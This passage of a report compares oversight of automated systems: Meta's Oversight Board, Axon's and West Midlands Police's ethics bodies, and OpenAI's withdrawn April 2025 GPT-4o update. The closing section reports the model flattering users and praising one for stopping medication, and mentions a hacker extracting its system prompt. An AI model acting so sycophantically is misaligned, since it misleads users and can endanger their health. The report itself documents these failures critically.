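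In April 2020, nurses' complaints at Michigan reached people with the authority to act, who switched the alerts off. This part of the hospital's oversight worked, and it also cost the least. A small hospital can copy it with a named doctor, a phone number and a daily count of alerts per patient. It doesn't need a data scientist to notice the share of flagged patients rising from 9% to 21%, as it did at Michigan. But these measures can't catch failures that staff don't notice. No nurse complained about the 1,709 patients the model never flagged, and finding them took a research team with access to 38,455 hospital stays.

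## Meta's Oversight Board and automated content moderation

Meta's Oversight Board also depends on complaints, which come from people who think Meta was wrong to remove a post from Facebook, Instagram or Threads, or wrong to leave one up. Software often made the original decision. According to Digital Journal, the board began work in 2020 with academics, media veterans and civil society figures as members. It can order Meta to restore or remove a single post, and Meta must comply, but it can't order Meta to retrain, restrict or switch off the software that made the mistake. Michigan's hospital committee switched off its sepsis alert even though it had no formal veto.

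### How the board is built

The Oversight Board's *Charter* (2023) provides for 11 to 40 members, each serving at most three three-year terms. Meta chose the first co-chairs, then chose the other original members with them. Now a committee of the board finds candidates, the whole board votes on them, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint them. Meta funds the trust, and a company owned by the trust employs the staff and pays the members.

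The trustees can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, and never for a decision about content. Co-chairs have less protection in that role. The Oversight Board's *Bylaws* (2025) let the managers of the trust's company, who are the trustees and the co-chairs, remove a co-chair from the role without citing specific grounds, though the person stays on the board. Meta appoints the trustees. According to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*, they have included a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School, who seem unlikely to take instructions from a social media company.

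Funding is the weaker point in the Oversight Board's independence. According to the Board, Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million later. These contributions are irrevocable, so Meta can't take them back after a ruling it dislikes, but it alone decides whether to give more.

The board's ruling on a post is binding unless carrying it out would break the law. Its policy recommendations are advisory, and Meta only has to respond to them publicly within 60 days. The board judges posts against Meta's own content policies and values, with attention to human rights norms, so it can interpret unclear rules but can't replace bad ones. It can't review WhatsApp, private messages or Marketplace listings. Meta can change the bylaws on what users may appeal if it consults the board and the trustees consent.

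### From appeal to ruling

Suppose Meta removes a user's post and rejects her final appeal on 1 March. The bylaws give her 15 days to appeal to the board, and she files on the last day, 16 March. The board's staff sort incoming cases by a selection committee's criteria, and the committee chooses by majority vote. It has up to 90 days, until 14 June.

Staff then assign the case to a panel of five members, chosen at random except that at least one must come from the region the post mainly affects. Meta supplies the post, its history and the reasons for the removal. The panel can ask for more information, but Meta may refuse on legal, privacy, safety or technical grounds, or if it decides that the panel doesn't reasonably need it. The panel meets in private and tries to reach consensus. If it fails, the majority decides, nobody may abstain, and the written decision includes the dissenting views.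 The draft goes to the whole board, which can vote by majority to send the case to a new panel.

The board aims to finish by about 12 September, 90 days after it published its selection of the case. Meta then has seven days to act. By that point, 202 days will have passed since Meta rejected the appeal.

| Step | Standard case | Expedited case |
|---|---|---|
| User goes to the board | Within 15 days of Meta's final decision | Usually none: Meta refers the case |
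| Board selects the case | Up to 90 days | Co-chairs decide |
| Board rules | Aim of 90 days | At most 30 days, no full-board vote |
| Meta restores or removes the post | Within 7 days | Within 7 days |
| Meta answers recommendations | Within 60 days | Within 60 days |

The co-chairs can also speed up a case the board has already selected, but only with Meta's consent. Even 30 days is too slow for a post about next week's election, so the board can't replace the people who handle urgent alerts.

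### A post about breast cancer

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. Five of its eight photographs of symptoms showed uncovered nipples. Facebook, as Meta was then called, banned most nudity but expressly allowed nipples in posts that raise awareness of breast cancer. A classifier, a program trained to sort images into categories, removed the post anyway. According to the board's decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the software did not recognise the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese at the top of the picture.

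The written rules were also inconsistent. Facebook's standards contained the exception, but Instagram's guidelines didn't mention it. The removal notice cited only Instagram's guidelines, so a user who checked them would have concluded that the automated removal was correct.

Facebook noticed the error only after the board took the case. It restored the post in December, after the campaign was over, then argued that the board should drop the case because nobody disagreed any more. The board refused. Had it agreed, the company could have avoided any embarrassing ruling by restoring the post first.

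Facebook had already restored the user's post when the board ruled in January 2021, so any further change depended on the board's recommendations. The board asked Facebook to tell people when software had removed their post, offer an appeal to a human in certain cases, improve its detection of text on images, and make clear which set of rules prevailed. It also asked for regular audits of a representative sample of automated removals.

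Facebook improved its text detection in July 2021 as a result of a case about one picture. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that in 30 days of February and March 2023, the change helped send 2,500 posts to human reviewers that the software would previously have removed. That is about 83 posts a day, which would take about 14 hours to review at ten minutes each, so the correction used up review capacity. The 2,500 figure is Meta's own, and it doesn't show how many of the posts stayed up.

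The problem persisted despite the improvement. In a later decision on breast cancer content, the Oversight Board cited its 2021 recommendations again and criticised inconsistent enforcement.

### A cartoon in the wrong bank

Meta keeps collections, called banks, of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules. Software converts each banked image into a string of data, called a hash, and looks for matches among posts. Depending on the bank's settings, a match can lead to removal without anyone looking at the post, so one human judgement can determine what happens to every copy of an image.

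In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest that showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta's software removed it in January 2022 because somebody had wrongly added the image to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations. The post had been viewed three times. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered this bank, so either two people made the same mistake or the safeguard failed. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, on incitement to violence, which the post had not broken either.

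The software had also removed other people's copies of the cartoon. Meta barred the board from publishing the total, arguing that the number would not accurately reflect the quality of its banks. But 215 of the affected users appealed, and 210 of them (98%) won. The cartoon stayed in the bank even though Meta's reviewers had decided 210 times that it was harmless.

Meta's automated monitoring worked as intended, alerting an engineering team to the removals and successful appeals around the time this post came down. A month later, when the board raised the case, Meta still hadn't reviewed the image. The board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for judging it. Another monitor would not have helped, because nobody with authority over the bank had acted on the existing alert.

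The case reached the board partly by luck. Users can appeal to the board only if they still disagree with Meta after its internal appeals, so the 210 users who won had no grounds to do so. This user was apparently one of the five who lost. If Meta's reviewers had been slightly more accurate and all 215 users had won, none of them could have appealed to the board about the faulty bank.

After the board selected the case, Meta took the cartoon out of the bank and reversed all the remaining removals and the penalties on users' accounts. Meta restored the Colombian user's post about a month after removing it, and the board ruled about seven months later, in September. As with the breast cancer post, the board's decision to take the case prompted the restoration.

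The board recommended that a high rate of successful appeals should trigger a new review of a banked image, that Meta should set a time limit for removing mistakenly banked images, and that it should publish error rates for each content policy. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* reports that the company agreed to partly implement the first recommendation. Meta also expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against an image after a small number of successful appeals. If the breaker had tripped after ten successful appeals, and the appeals had arrived gradually, about 200 of the 215 people who appealed over the cartoon might not have needed to.

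Meta also said that some established banks already flagged images with high appeal rates within 48 hours. The company would not set one time limit for every bank, because they serve different purposes and no single team runs them.

Meta refused to publish the error rates, saying that figures for one part of the system could mislead because a later step may correct an earlier error. This is a fair point about statistics in general, but in the cartoon case the later step was the user's appeal, and Meta's reviewer replaced one wrong reason with another.

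### Precedent as a substitute for volume

The bylaws require the board to publish the number and type of its cases every year and to report how promptly Meta responds, but not to publish its own median decision time. The rules allow a rough estimate of its capacity. Forty members could fill eight panels of five. If each panel spent the full 90 days on one case at a time, the board would decide about 32 standard cases a year. Members can sit on several panels at once, and the board has a shorter procedure for cases in which Meta admits its mistake, so the real number can be higher, though it is unlikely to reach the thousands.

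For comparison, Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes between users and platforms in the EU, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and more than half were eligible. At 32 cases a year, the Oversight Board would need about 375 years to hear 12,000 disputes. Where Appeals Centre Europe could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, though people who file complaints are not a random sample of users.

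The argument for such a small board is that it doesn't need to hear every case. Under the charter, it looks for cases with the greatest potential to guide future decisions. If thousands of wrong removals have the same cause, one case can reveal that cause, and fixing it corrects them all. The cartoon is close to a perfect example, because a single entry in a bank caused every removal.

The share of errors that the board's rulings can eliminate depends on how the errors are distributed among their causes. Suppose a moderation system's wrong removals have 1,000 separate causes, the board rules on 32 wrong removals a year, and each ruling eliminates one cause completely. If every cause produces the same number of errors, the board eliminates about 3% of them, however it chooses its cases. Suppose instead that the second largest cause produces half as many errors as the largest, the third a third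 as many, and so on. If the board picks 32 wrong removals at random, it tends to pick those with large causes and eliminates about 35% of the errors on average. If it could pick the 32 largest causes, it would eliminate 54%.

Choosing a representative sample can make up for reviewing far fewer cases, but only when a few causes produce a large share of the errors. Mistakes about posts that depend on a local joke or a family quarrel have no such common cause, so correcting one does not help prevent the next.

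The board doesn't choose representative cases. Its selection criteria favour posts that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. A fault that removes a million harmless recipes might be passed over for one post about a war. The board also has little means of knowing which faults are large. Before it heard of the cartoon, Meta's own data already showed that 98% of appeals against the cartoon's removal had succeeded. The audit that the board requested in the breast cancer case would have been a better way to find such faults than waiting for appeals.

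A ruling doesn't automatically fix the problem that led to it either. Under the charter, earlier decisions are "highly persuasive" for the board's own later rulings, but Meta has to extend them only to "identical content with parallel context", and only where it judges this technically and operationally feasible. This duty covers a second copy of the cartoon but not a different drawing of police violence. Nor does it cover changes to a classifier, which the board can only recommend.

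The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and lists 74% of them, about 235, as "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". That category includes work Meta was already doing, which the board did not bring about. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reported a similar figure as "implemented about 75%", which is a stronger claim. Meta's latest count, in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), covers 326 recommendations up to the end of 2025. Meta had committed to implementing or exploring 80% of them, but it can explore a recommendation and then do nothing.

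### The policy change of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would drop its fact-checkers and relax its rules on hate speech. The decision "blindsided" the board, according to *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision to relax hate speech* (Hetzner, 2025). Meta did not violate the board's charter, which lets the company ask the board for policy advice but doesn't require it to.

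The announcement changed both the reference standard and the automated monitoring. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that Meta lifted its restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill. It also stopped scanning proactively for "less severe policy violations" and focused its software on terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud instead. Zuckerberg said that the earlier system had made too many mistakes, but Meta published no error rates to support this, and it had refused to give the board the same kind of figures after the cartoon case.

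The board had itself criticised software that removed too much. Less scanning should mean fewer cases like the breast cancer post, but it should also leave more abuse up until somebody reports it. Neither the board nor anyone else outside Meta had the data to judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. In April 2025 the board rebuked the company and made 17 advisory recommendations, including better enforcement of the rules on bullying and harassment.

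Meta did consult the board on a later step, expanding Community Notes outside the United States. The feature lets users add context to other people's posts. The German site FinanzNachrichten (2026) reported that in September 2026, when Meta planned to test the feature in 16 Latin American countries, the board saw benefits for free expression but warned of risks.

### The money runs down

On 2 April 2026, the technology newsletter Platformer reported in *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* that, according to unnamed sources, Meta had told board members it might stop paying after 2028. The sources said Meta had already cut funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff expected more layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) noted that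 Meta had also handed more of its moderation to AI and to users that year.

Eight weeks later the board announced that Meta had committed enough extra money to keep it running through 2028. The sum was $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. In 2024 Meta had pledged at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), so the new money is less than half of one year's funding at the old rate. An irrevocable trust protects the board from sudden punishment, but not from a gradual decline in Meta's funding.

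Meta's funding does not seem to have made the board less critical. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reported that in June the board said an account ban raised "serious questions" about due process. The board also had harsh words about deepfakes and elections in the autumn. A smaller budget would more likely reduce the number of cases the board can investigate, and outsiders have no list of the cases it would have taken with more staff.

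### Generative AI

The board has dealt with generative AI mainly as a source of posts. In the second half of 2025 it issued its first decision on an AI-faked celebrity endorsement, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). In a 2026 case, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, Meta had chosen to leave up a deepfake of a local politician, but the board ordered its removal because the video contained hate speech against refugees. MediaPost's *Oversight Board* (2026) reported that the board called Meta's protection against deepfakes inadequate in two decisions that September. Meta's *Oversight Board* page also lists a sexualised AI video that the board ordered removed and a pending case about an AI-generated Buddhist monk who asks for donations.

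The Oversight Board's bylaws define the content it reviews as material created by users and exclude private messages, so a harmful answer from one of Meta's own chatbots would seem to fall outside its remit. The board does not approve the AI systems that moderate posts, but it can examine their mistakes afterwards, one post at a time. Meta wrote in its 2026 integrity reports that it was beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules.

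Paolo Carozza, one of the board's co-chairs, argues in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that continuous review keeps "meaningful human judgement" in decisions that companies increasingly have to automate. He also offers to share the board's lessons with AI developers. The work on precedent probably transfers best, because when a chatbot gives thousands of people the same wrong answer, the errors have a common cause, as they did with the banked cartoon. A developer would still have to give the board some power over the model, which Meta has not done with its classifiers.

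The limits showed again on 20 October 2026, when the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on Meta's handling of elections in Brazil and elsewhere, and of the Instagram account of "No Kings", an American protest movement. Combs (2026) reports, in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals, while critics complained of suppression. A glitch looks the same to a user as a deliberate removal, and telling them apart takes internal records. Unlike a ruling on a post, a public statement by the co-chairs doesn't oblige Meta to do anything.

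### Legitimacy and power

Critics have long complained that the board is slow and opaque. Chala's *Algorithms, appeals, and avenues* names the journalist Casey Newton among those who object to its pace. The more serious criticism is that the board gives Meta legitimacy without giving anyone else power. Meta can point to a panel of eminent people ruling on its hardest posts, while its own executives set the rules, the software's sensitivity and the number of reviewers.

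The events of 2025 and 2026 support this charge. On 19 March 2026 Turner praised the board as "an industry-leading model of independent oversight". The report that Meta had discussed ending the board's funding came two weeks later.

The board responds by citing its record. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reported in December 2025 that the board, in a review of its first five years, admitted to "frustrations" but also claimed to have won more transparency and more respect for free expression. In response to the board's recommendations, Meta began labelling AI-made content. Meta also improved the notices it sends users when it removes their posts after a government reports them as illegal, and close to 100% of these users now get one. The record also includes the 2,500 breast cancer posts in a month and the cartoon, which might otherwise have stayed in Meta's bank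 for a long time.

This shows that the board has some effect, since Meta would not have rebuilt part of its image detection if it wanted the board only for show. But most of the successes are changes Meta was willing to make, and the board can't compel Meta to make others. The clearest example is the board's request for the image banks' error rates, which would let outsiders check whether the circuit breaker has made cases like the cartoon rarer. Meta has told the board to expect no further updates on that request.

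## Advisory boards in policing: Axon and West Midlands Police

Some oversight bodies can only advise, unlike the Oversight Board, whose decisions on individual posts are binding. Axon Enterprise, which makes Tasers and is the largest American producer of police body cameras, had an advisory board from 2018 to 2022. West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area in England, has had one since 2019. Each board helped to halt a product, though Axon's collapsed in the process.

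### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon set up its board to advise on new AI products, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). By 2019 the board had eleven outside members from computer science, law, civil liberties and law enforcement. Axon chose the first members, and existing members approved later ones. Each member could take $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, but some took no payment.

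The board's main strength was its access to information about Axon's products. Axon promised to consult it before launching any product that raised ethical concerns, and to explain what data its algorithms used. Members sent written questions to the engineers and got detailed answers. In return they signed agreements to keep products confidential until Axon made them public.

Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited declined to join the board, some because of the confidentiality agreements. In April 2018 about 40 civil rights groups wrote to the new board that live face recognition on body cameras was unethical whatever the safeguards. They added that an ethics process would not be legitimate unless it centred on people from heavily policed communities.

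The board spent much of its first year on face recognition. It examined three uses it expected to be less controversial: identifying drivers who had forgotten their licences, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. Even here, members could not estimate the benefit of identifying drivers, because they could not establish how often officers took drivers to the station just to check who they were. They also worried that police would extend a tool built for one purpose to others.

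In June 2019 the board concluded that the technology was not reliable enough for body cameras and that it worked less well on people of colour, women and the young. The board would not reconsider until the technology was far more accurate and performed equally well across groups. Axon agreed the same day (Policing Project, *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras*, 2019).

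The promise required little change from Axon, because the company had told the board that none of its staff were building face matching into a product. It was also conditional. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said in a statement quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* that the company would not be commercialising face matching on its body cameras "at this time".

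The board had other successes. Axon adopted nearly all of the board's advice on a licence plate reader, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*, and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media.

### The vote on Taser-armed drones

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the board's review, which lasted more than a year. American police were shooting and killing more than a thousand people a year. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so an officer facing an armed person often can't get close enough to use one and may shoot instead. The board limited its review to these situations, where it thought the case for the drone was strongest.

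The board's members first designed the safest pilot they could, then voted on whether Axon should run it. Under their design, a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before an officer could fire it, local legislators would have to authorise the drones, and police would publish video of each use. Axon could disable the drones of any force that misused them. Designing the pilot before voting was sensible because it gave Axon conditions to follow even if it went ahead against the board's advice.

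In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. The minority thought the safeguards were good enough to justify a trial in a few cities, given how many lives were at stake. The majority doubted that police would follow them. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and in a typical year about 1,100 officers in Florida alone were working for one agency after being fired by another. In one study of ordinary Tasers, Chicago officers who received them used force 10% more often overall and did not use their guns any less, although incidents fell after Axon changed its training materials. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how police would behave, which a small pilot in well-run cities would not have settled.

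Less than three weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The drones might sit in school ceilings until a remote operator, using cameras throughout the building, flew one at the attacker. The board had never evaluated this use, and it had warned Axon for years against live surveillance. Members also pointed out that mass shooters often wear body armour, which can stop a Taser from working.

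Axon told the board shortly before going public. Barry Friedman, a law professor and the board's former chair, said he had "begged" Smith to consult the members first, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). In his defence, Smith said the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

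Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June, four days after the announcement. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time Axon had also bypassed its commitment to consult them. Axon paused the project, and the board disbanded.

The board's members considered the drone announcement a breach of Axon's promise to hold a discussion before launching a product. Axon could argue that it had kept the promise as worded, because the drone was only a plan. But an announcement can commit a company almost as firmly as a launch, so a promise to consult should cover both.

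### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

Axon later set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which is also advisory. It already had a Community Advisory Coalition of local leaders, created at the old board's urging. Smith also kept pursuing the drone idea, and by January 2023 he was trying to win over teachers and policymakers. The Markup reported in September 2023 that Axon had bought a maker of military drones.

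In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). Up to 50 officers would wear them until the end of the month, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. The police had flagged 6,341 people for the cameras to detect.

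In an Associated Press report carried by the Daily Herald, Friedman said Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. He objected to using such technology "unless there's some clear indication of the benefits". Smith replied that the trial was "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. This was consistent with his 2019 wording, since a company can run a trial without commercialising anything.

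Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that Alberta's privacy commissioner objected that the police had not obtained approval. It also quotes a critic who found it "baffling" that Edmonton would test what Axon's own experts had warned against. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), the researcher Kate Robertson called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

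The 2019 advice left open the later use of face recognition, and the board had said it would reconsider the question once its conditions were met. By 2025 the technology might have come closer to meeting them, but the board no longer existed, so Axon could decide for itself whether the technology was ready.

### The committee in the West Midlands

Data scientists in West Midlands Police's Data Analytics Lab build tools that, for example, forecast reoffending. An ethics committee of academics, specialists and lay members has reviewed the lab's projects since 2019. According to *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024), it was the first specialist committee of its kind in British policing.

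The committee belongs to the office of the police and crime commissioner, an elected official who holds the force to account. The committee has no budget or powers of its own, and the chief constable decides whether to use a tool. But unlike Axon's board, it is hosted by an office separate from the people it advises.

The committee meets in private every three months and publishes most of its papers and minutes. It can advise the force to approve a project, approve it with minor or major amendments, or reject it. It can also ask for more information. It can advise the force to keep or change a policy already in operation.

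The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020) record a committee meeting held one morning in July. The lab had already dropped a plan to predict violence from reports of community tension because the data did not support it. Members asked whether police would use a tool's forecasts of knife crime hotspots to justify searching people without suspicion, and they voted unanimously for more information. They wanted major amendments to a project on drug gangs that exploit children because it could criminalise the victims.

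The committee's meeting was scheduled for two and a half hours. The agenda included five of the lab's projects and a submission from a national programme, which left about 25 minutes for each.

### Predicting "most serious violence"

The national programme was the National Data Analytics Solution, which the Home Office funded and several forces supported. One of its tools would give everyone known to the police a risk score for committing a first serious violent offence with a gun or knife, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Item 3 Briefing Note NDAS MSV* (2019). The tool drew on data from four forces.

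The developers believed that 54 of every 100 people the tool rated as high risk in the West Midlands, and 74 of every 100 in West Yorkshire, would go on to commit such an offence. This share of correct positive predictions is called precision. Even on these figures, 46 of every 100 people flagged in the West Midlands would have been flagged wrongly. A police interviewee told Oswald and colleagues that the committee kept replying that 54% wasn't good enough.

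The team then discovered that a flaw in the code had inflated the figures. In the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to the WMP Ethics Committee July 2020* (2020), it told the committee that the real precision was "significantly lower". The committee could hardly have found the flaw from briefing papers.

After fixing the code, the team changed which offences the tool predicted. It got the best precision by dropping the requirements that the offence be a person's first and involve a weapon. But this made the tool less useful for prevention. The team acknowledged that many of the people with the highest scores were already well known to the police, who had often tried to intervene.

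The new version still had lower precision than the team had originally claimed. The submission gave the example of a list of 2,000 people at "elevated risk", of whom at least 600 would commit serious violence within two years. When reviewing another tool, the committee had asked developers to state how many people a model would identify, how many of those it would identify wrongly, and how many it would miss. We can estimate these numbers from the submission, which said that a person picked at random from about 400,000 had a 1.9% chance of being a violent offender. That implies about 7,600 offenders. If that rate covers the same two years, the tool would wrongly identify up to 1,400 of the 2,000 people on the list and miss about 7,000 offenders.

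The team therefore proposed using the scores only alongside the police's own judgement. It used past data for Project Guardian, a local operation against knife crime, to check which people on Guardian's list the tool also rated as elevated risk. The last row of the table is derived from the two above it.

| Group | People | Committed serious violence within two years | Of these, with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
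| Everyone on Guardian's list | 65 | 24 (37%) | 8 |
| Also flagged by the tool | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 |
| Not flagged by the tool | 36 | 11 (31%) | 2 |

If the police had concentrated on the 29 people on both lists, they would have set aside 11 of the 24 who went on to commit serious violence. More than half of the 29 did not commit serious violence. With numbers this small, the gap between 45% and 31% could easily be due to chance. The team called the results preliminary and said the model was not ready for use.

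The project never went into use. One committee member recalled that the committee had asked for it to be cancelled because it was so inaccurate, and the police interviewee said the force had shelved it "partly" as a result. By June 2021 the project was officially on hold "due to the inclusion of predictive analytics", according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note NDAS VC Prep for June Submission* (2021).

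The committee members objected before the coding error was found, while the figures still looked good. If they had accepted 54%, the force would have had less reason to wait and might have been using the tool when the error was discovered. The error might have ended the project even without a committee.

### How much the committee changes

Oswald and colleagues interviewed 26 people, including ten committee members and six from the lab and the police, and compared their accounts with the minutes. Their study is the fullest evaluation of the committee's influence, but it is not independent, because its lead author, Marion Oswald, has chaired the committee from the start. She also wrote an earlier study of it as an "observing participant".

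One police interviewee could not recall ignoring any of the committee's recommendations. When the committee raised concerns about bias, the lab removed records of searches that had found nothing from the data in its reoffending model, and another interviewee said this had not made the model less accurate. A third complained that the committee had too much influence, because finished tools went unused while staff waited for permission they did not need. That interviewee saw this as a confusion of roles, but it also suggests that an advisory body can gain something close to a veto if people get used to waiting for its approval.

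The committee is much weaker once a tool is running. It has no fixed procedure for calling live projects back for review, and no public document records whether the force followed its advice on each project. Between September 2021 and April 2022, the reoffending model's precision was only 38%, so most of the people it flagged as likely to turn to high-harm crime did not do so. The lab reported this in November 2022. The minutes record no comment from the committee, although its members had earlier objected to a figure of 54% for another model. They may have judged this model differently because it dealt with known offenders, or they may have overlooked the figure. A rebuilt version did better in early tests.

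On 17 September 2025, according to The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, the committee asked the force how it would manage officers' access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and whether they would be trained. An assistant chief constable replied that a policy already set out the permitted uses. A month later the force used AI in a report that justified banning fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The report cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The committee had asked about Copilot beforehand, but it had no means of checking whether officers followed the policy.

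The committee's future is uncertain because it exists only within the police and crime commissioner's office, and the British government announced in November 2025 that it would abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028.

### Where the influence came from

Early access probably helped both bodies most from day to day. The Axon board wrote in 2019 that it could suggest design changes before they became too expensive, and the West Midlands committee often sees a project while it is still a proposal. Developers can take advice at that stage without discarding much work or being embarrassed. But access depends on goodwill, and Axon's board lost that access on the one occasion when the company's chief executive was in a hurry.

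Publicity helped Axon's board in 2019, when the company responded to a public report by making a public promise. The board had less control over publicity than it seemed to, because its members' confidentiality agreements covered products still in development. Axon had agreed to a public report on the drones, and its own announcement then freed the members to discuss them. If Axon had continued in secret and withdrawn its consent to a report, the members could have resigned but not explained why. In the West Midlands, publication is routine, which attracts fewer headlines but allows outsiders to check figures such as the 54%.

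The resignations led Axon to pause the drone project within days, after a year of study and a clear vote had failed to stop it. Having other jobs and little money at stake made it easier for the members to resign. Public anger about the drones must have contributed to the pause as well, and its effect can't be separated from that of the resignations. But the board could resign only once, and none of its members remained inside Axon to object when face recognition returned.

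An inside sponsor mattered most in the West Midlands. Tom McNeil, an adviser to the commissioner who later became assistant commissioner, championed the committee and sat in on its meetings. He had left his post by September 2024. Axon's nearest equivalent was Smith, who attended the board's meetings and then overruled it. The West Midlands members also stayed while police officers changed jobs every couple of years. At least six of the members at the July 2020 meeting were still attending four years later, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024).

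### For and against advisory boards

The best argument for a purely advisory board is candour. Axon's engineers answered every question the board asked in its first year, and the company described a weapon it had not yet built. Axon would probably have been more guarded with a board that could veto its products, and might have shown that board the ION drone only when it was nearly finished. Companies and police forces also lack expertise that outsiders will supply cheaply, such as the ability to recognise that 54% is a poor score.

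Speed is a weaker argument because the drone review took more than a year, even though an adviser can comment on a sketch without any formal procedure.

The main objection, which critics also make of Meta's board, is that such a board lends a company respectability without taking away any of its power. The civil rights groups raised a version of this in 2018, when they warned that a review without the people most affected would lack legitimacy. The events of 2022 proved them largely right about Axon, even though the board's members behaved honourably. The Electronic Frontier Foundation was one of the groups that signed the letter, and its litigation director, Jennifer Lynch, later joined the board and was among the nine members who resigned.

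A veto would have stopped the pilot that the board voted on, but Axon then announced a different use, in schools, so the veto would also have needed to cover changes of purpose. Without granting a veto, an organisation could still commit to answering its board's advice in writing and bringing live tools back for review on a fixed date. Oswald and colleagues recommend a public record of what happened to each piece of advice, and fixed dates or triggers for a tool's return. With such a trigger, the fall in the reoffending model's precision would have come before the committee as a separate agenda item.

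## The withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, a team at OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o before launch and reported that it felt off. Like the boards at Axon and in the West Midlands, the team could only advise. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it four days later.

The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. OpenAI's first of two post-mortems, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* gives a broader definition from earlier research, in which a sycophantic model single-mindedly pursues human approval, so its answers look better to the person judging them without being better. By this definition, a chatbot that politely agrees with a patient's wrong self-diagnosis is sycophantic even if it doesn't flatter the patient.

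### From launch to rollback

The second post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives most of the dates. The company started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It included little detail in its release notes because it expected users to notice little change. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

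Over the weekend, OpenAI's staff watched the early usage data while users posted examples. One person jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Among the more worrying examples, Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* reported that a Reddit user said ChatGPT had told them it was proud of them for stopping their medication. OpenAI declined to comment on that case. On Sunday, Altman publicly admitted that ChatGPT had become "annoying", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*.

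Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) printed both versions, which a hacker had extracted. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem. The new prompt was a stopgap. A company can rewrite a prompt in minutes because the model itself stays the same, but this also limits the effect.

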